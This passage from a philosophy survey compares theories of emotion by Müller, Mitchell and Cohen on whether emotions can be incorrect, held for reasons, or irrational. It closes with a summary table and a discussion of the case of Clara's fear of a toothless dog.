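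Müller's theory also accounts well for Clara's case. It is not irrational to see a pencil as bent while knowing that it is straight. But it would be irrational to return the pencil to the shop and complain that it was bent, because the complaint would rest on an appearance that the customer rejected. If fear is a way of taking a stand against something, Clara takes a stand against Fido much as the customer objects to the pencil, on the basis of an appearance she rejects.

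In *Who Needs Values When We Have Valuing?*, his comments on Müller's book, de Sousa objects that the term "position-taking" suggests voluntary control, while emotions typically come over us passively. He prefers to speak of attitudes. Clara can't just decide not to be afraid, whereas the shopper could have kept quiet. Müller answers this kind of worry by saying that a response can be outside our control without being a form of perception.

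On Müller's theory, the motorbike must seem threatening to Maria before she is afraid, and her fear responds to that appearance. This raises the harder problem of whether she has reasons for finding it threatening. If she does, her fear may be rational only because that earlier state is, as Hume thought. If she doesn't, her fear rests on something that nobody can justify. Müller can reply that Maria could still respond badly to a justified appearance of danger, for instance by being far too frightened. But he still has to explain what justifies the appearance.

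Mitchell doubts that emotions always depend on an earlier awareness of value. In sudden terror, we don't seem to notice that something is terrifying and then react to it. Some emotions that are new to us also seem unconnected with anything we already cared about. And if we are aware of danger before we are afraid, we could judge that something is dangerous without relying on our fear, so we would have little to learn from our emotions. *In Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion* (Müller, 2021) defends the claim that awareness of value comes first. Müller could say that this awareness is sometimes too brief to notice, but Mitchell answers that this weakens a theory whose main support is a description of how emotions feel.

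### Mitchell on being moved by value

Mitchell keeps the idea that emotions are responses. In his review of Müller, he says that an emotional experience involves being moved by its object and the object's value. In *A Nietzschean theory of emotional experience* (2024), he describes emotions as positive or negative attitudes that we feel towards the apparent value of things. He says that we can't reduce them to judgments or perceptions, or understand them on the model of either.

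Since the value is only apparent, the feeling can be mistaken, but it is less clear what reasons a person could have for it. Mitchell, in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, answers two arguments against the view that emotional experiences can be reasons for evaluative beliefs. The view would make the jogger's fear a reason to believe that the dog is dangerous, but it wouldn't give her a reason to be afraid. If she becomes aware of the danger only by being afraid, her reason for fear can't be that she has already noticed it. Mitchell could agree with Deonna and Teroni that her reasons are the dog's teeth and the way it is lunging.

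De Sousa's comments on Müller also raise a problem for the phrase "towards value". He says an attitude towards a value would naturally be something like his own disapproval of the value of chastity. A jogger who is afraid of a dog doesn't have that kind of attitude towards danger. This may be only a dispute about wording, since Mitchell can say that the jogger is afraid of the dog and that her fear concerns its apparent danger.

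### Cohen's Kantian feelings

In *Feeling, Orientation and Agency in Kant*, Cohen (2021) finds in Kant a different theory of feeling, on which feelings are neither cognitions nor desires. They appraise a person's own activity by being pleasant or unpleasant, and so make her aware of how she is doing. Cohen compares them with proprioception, the sense by which we know how our limbs are placed and moving without having to think about it. Proprioception lets a runner keep track of her stride without stopping to examine it, and feelings likewise let us keep track of our activity without interrupting it.

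The theory explains how a feeling can evaluate something without being a judgment, but the feeling evaluates the person who has it. When Omar is angry with Leila, his feeling may represent his evening as going badly, which is true whether or not she has an excuse. To criticise his anger, we need to connect it with what she did. Cohen says that people cannot know what kind of feeling they have just by feeling it, and that judgment has to interpret the feeling in light of its context. If Omar's judgment connects his feeling with Leila, we may be criticising only that judgment when we call his anger unjustified. The objection about rationality is strongest against Cohen's account of how feelings are about things, which Uri Eran has questioned.

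Cohen acknowledges that bodily pleasures and pains also count as feelings in Kant's sense. She accepts that her theory will include some states that we don't ordinarily call emotions and exclude some that we do. That may be acceptable for the sake of a unified theory of feeling. But if toothache and anger are both feelings of this kind, then being such a feeling can't explain why only anger can be unreasonable.

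### Which theories meet which demands

| Theory | Can the feeling be incorrect? | Can a person have it for reasons? | Can it be irrational in light of her judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinz | Yes | No, it only has causes | No |
| Tappolet and Döring | Yes | Only if some perceptions depend on reasons | Not if it is like an illusion |
| Cowan's modified view | Yes | Yes | Not explained |
| Goldie | Yes, but unexplained | Yes, but unexplained | Not explained |
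| Deonna and Teroni | Yes, if a felt readiness can be | Yes | Yes, with Grzankowski's principle |
| Müller | Yes | Yes, if the appearance of value is justified | Yes |
| Mitchell | Yes | Yes, if features like the dog's teeth are enough | Yes, with Grzankowski's principle |
| Cohen | Not clearly, as regards other people | Perhaps only through judgment | Perhaps only through judgment |

The answers in the last column depend on an unsettled dispute about Clara. Döring and, more recently, Armitage hold that her fear is not irrational unless it affects what she does or how she reasons. If they are right, a theory of emotion does not have to meet the demand about judgment, so the perceptual theory's failure to meet it is not a flaw. The demand for reasons would remain. Even if Clara's fear of Fido is not irrational, it still makes sense to ask her why she is afraid, and "a dog bit me years ago"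 is still a poor justification for fearing a dog with no teeth.
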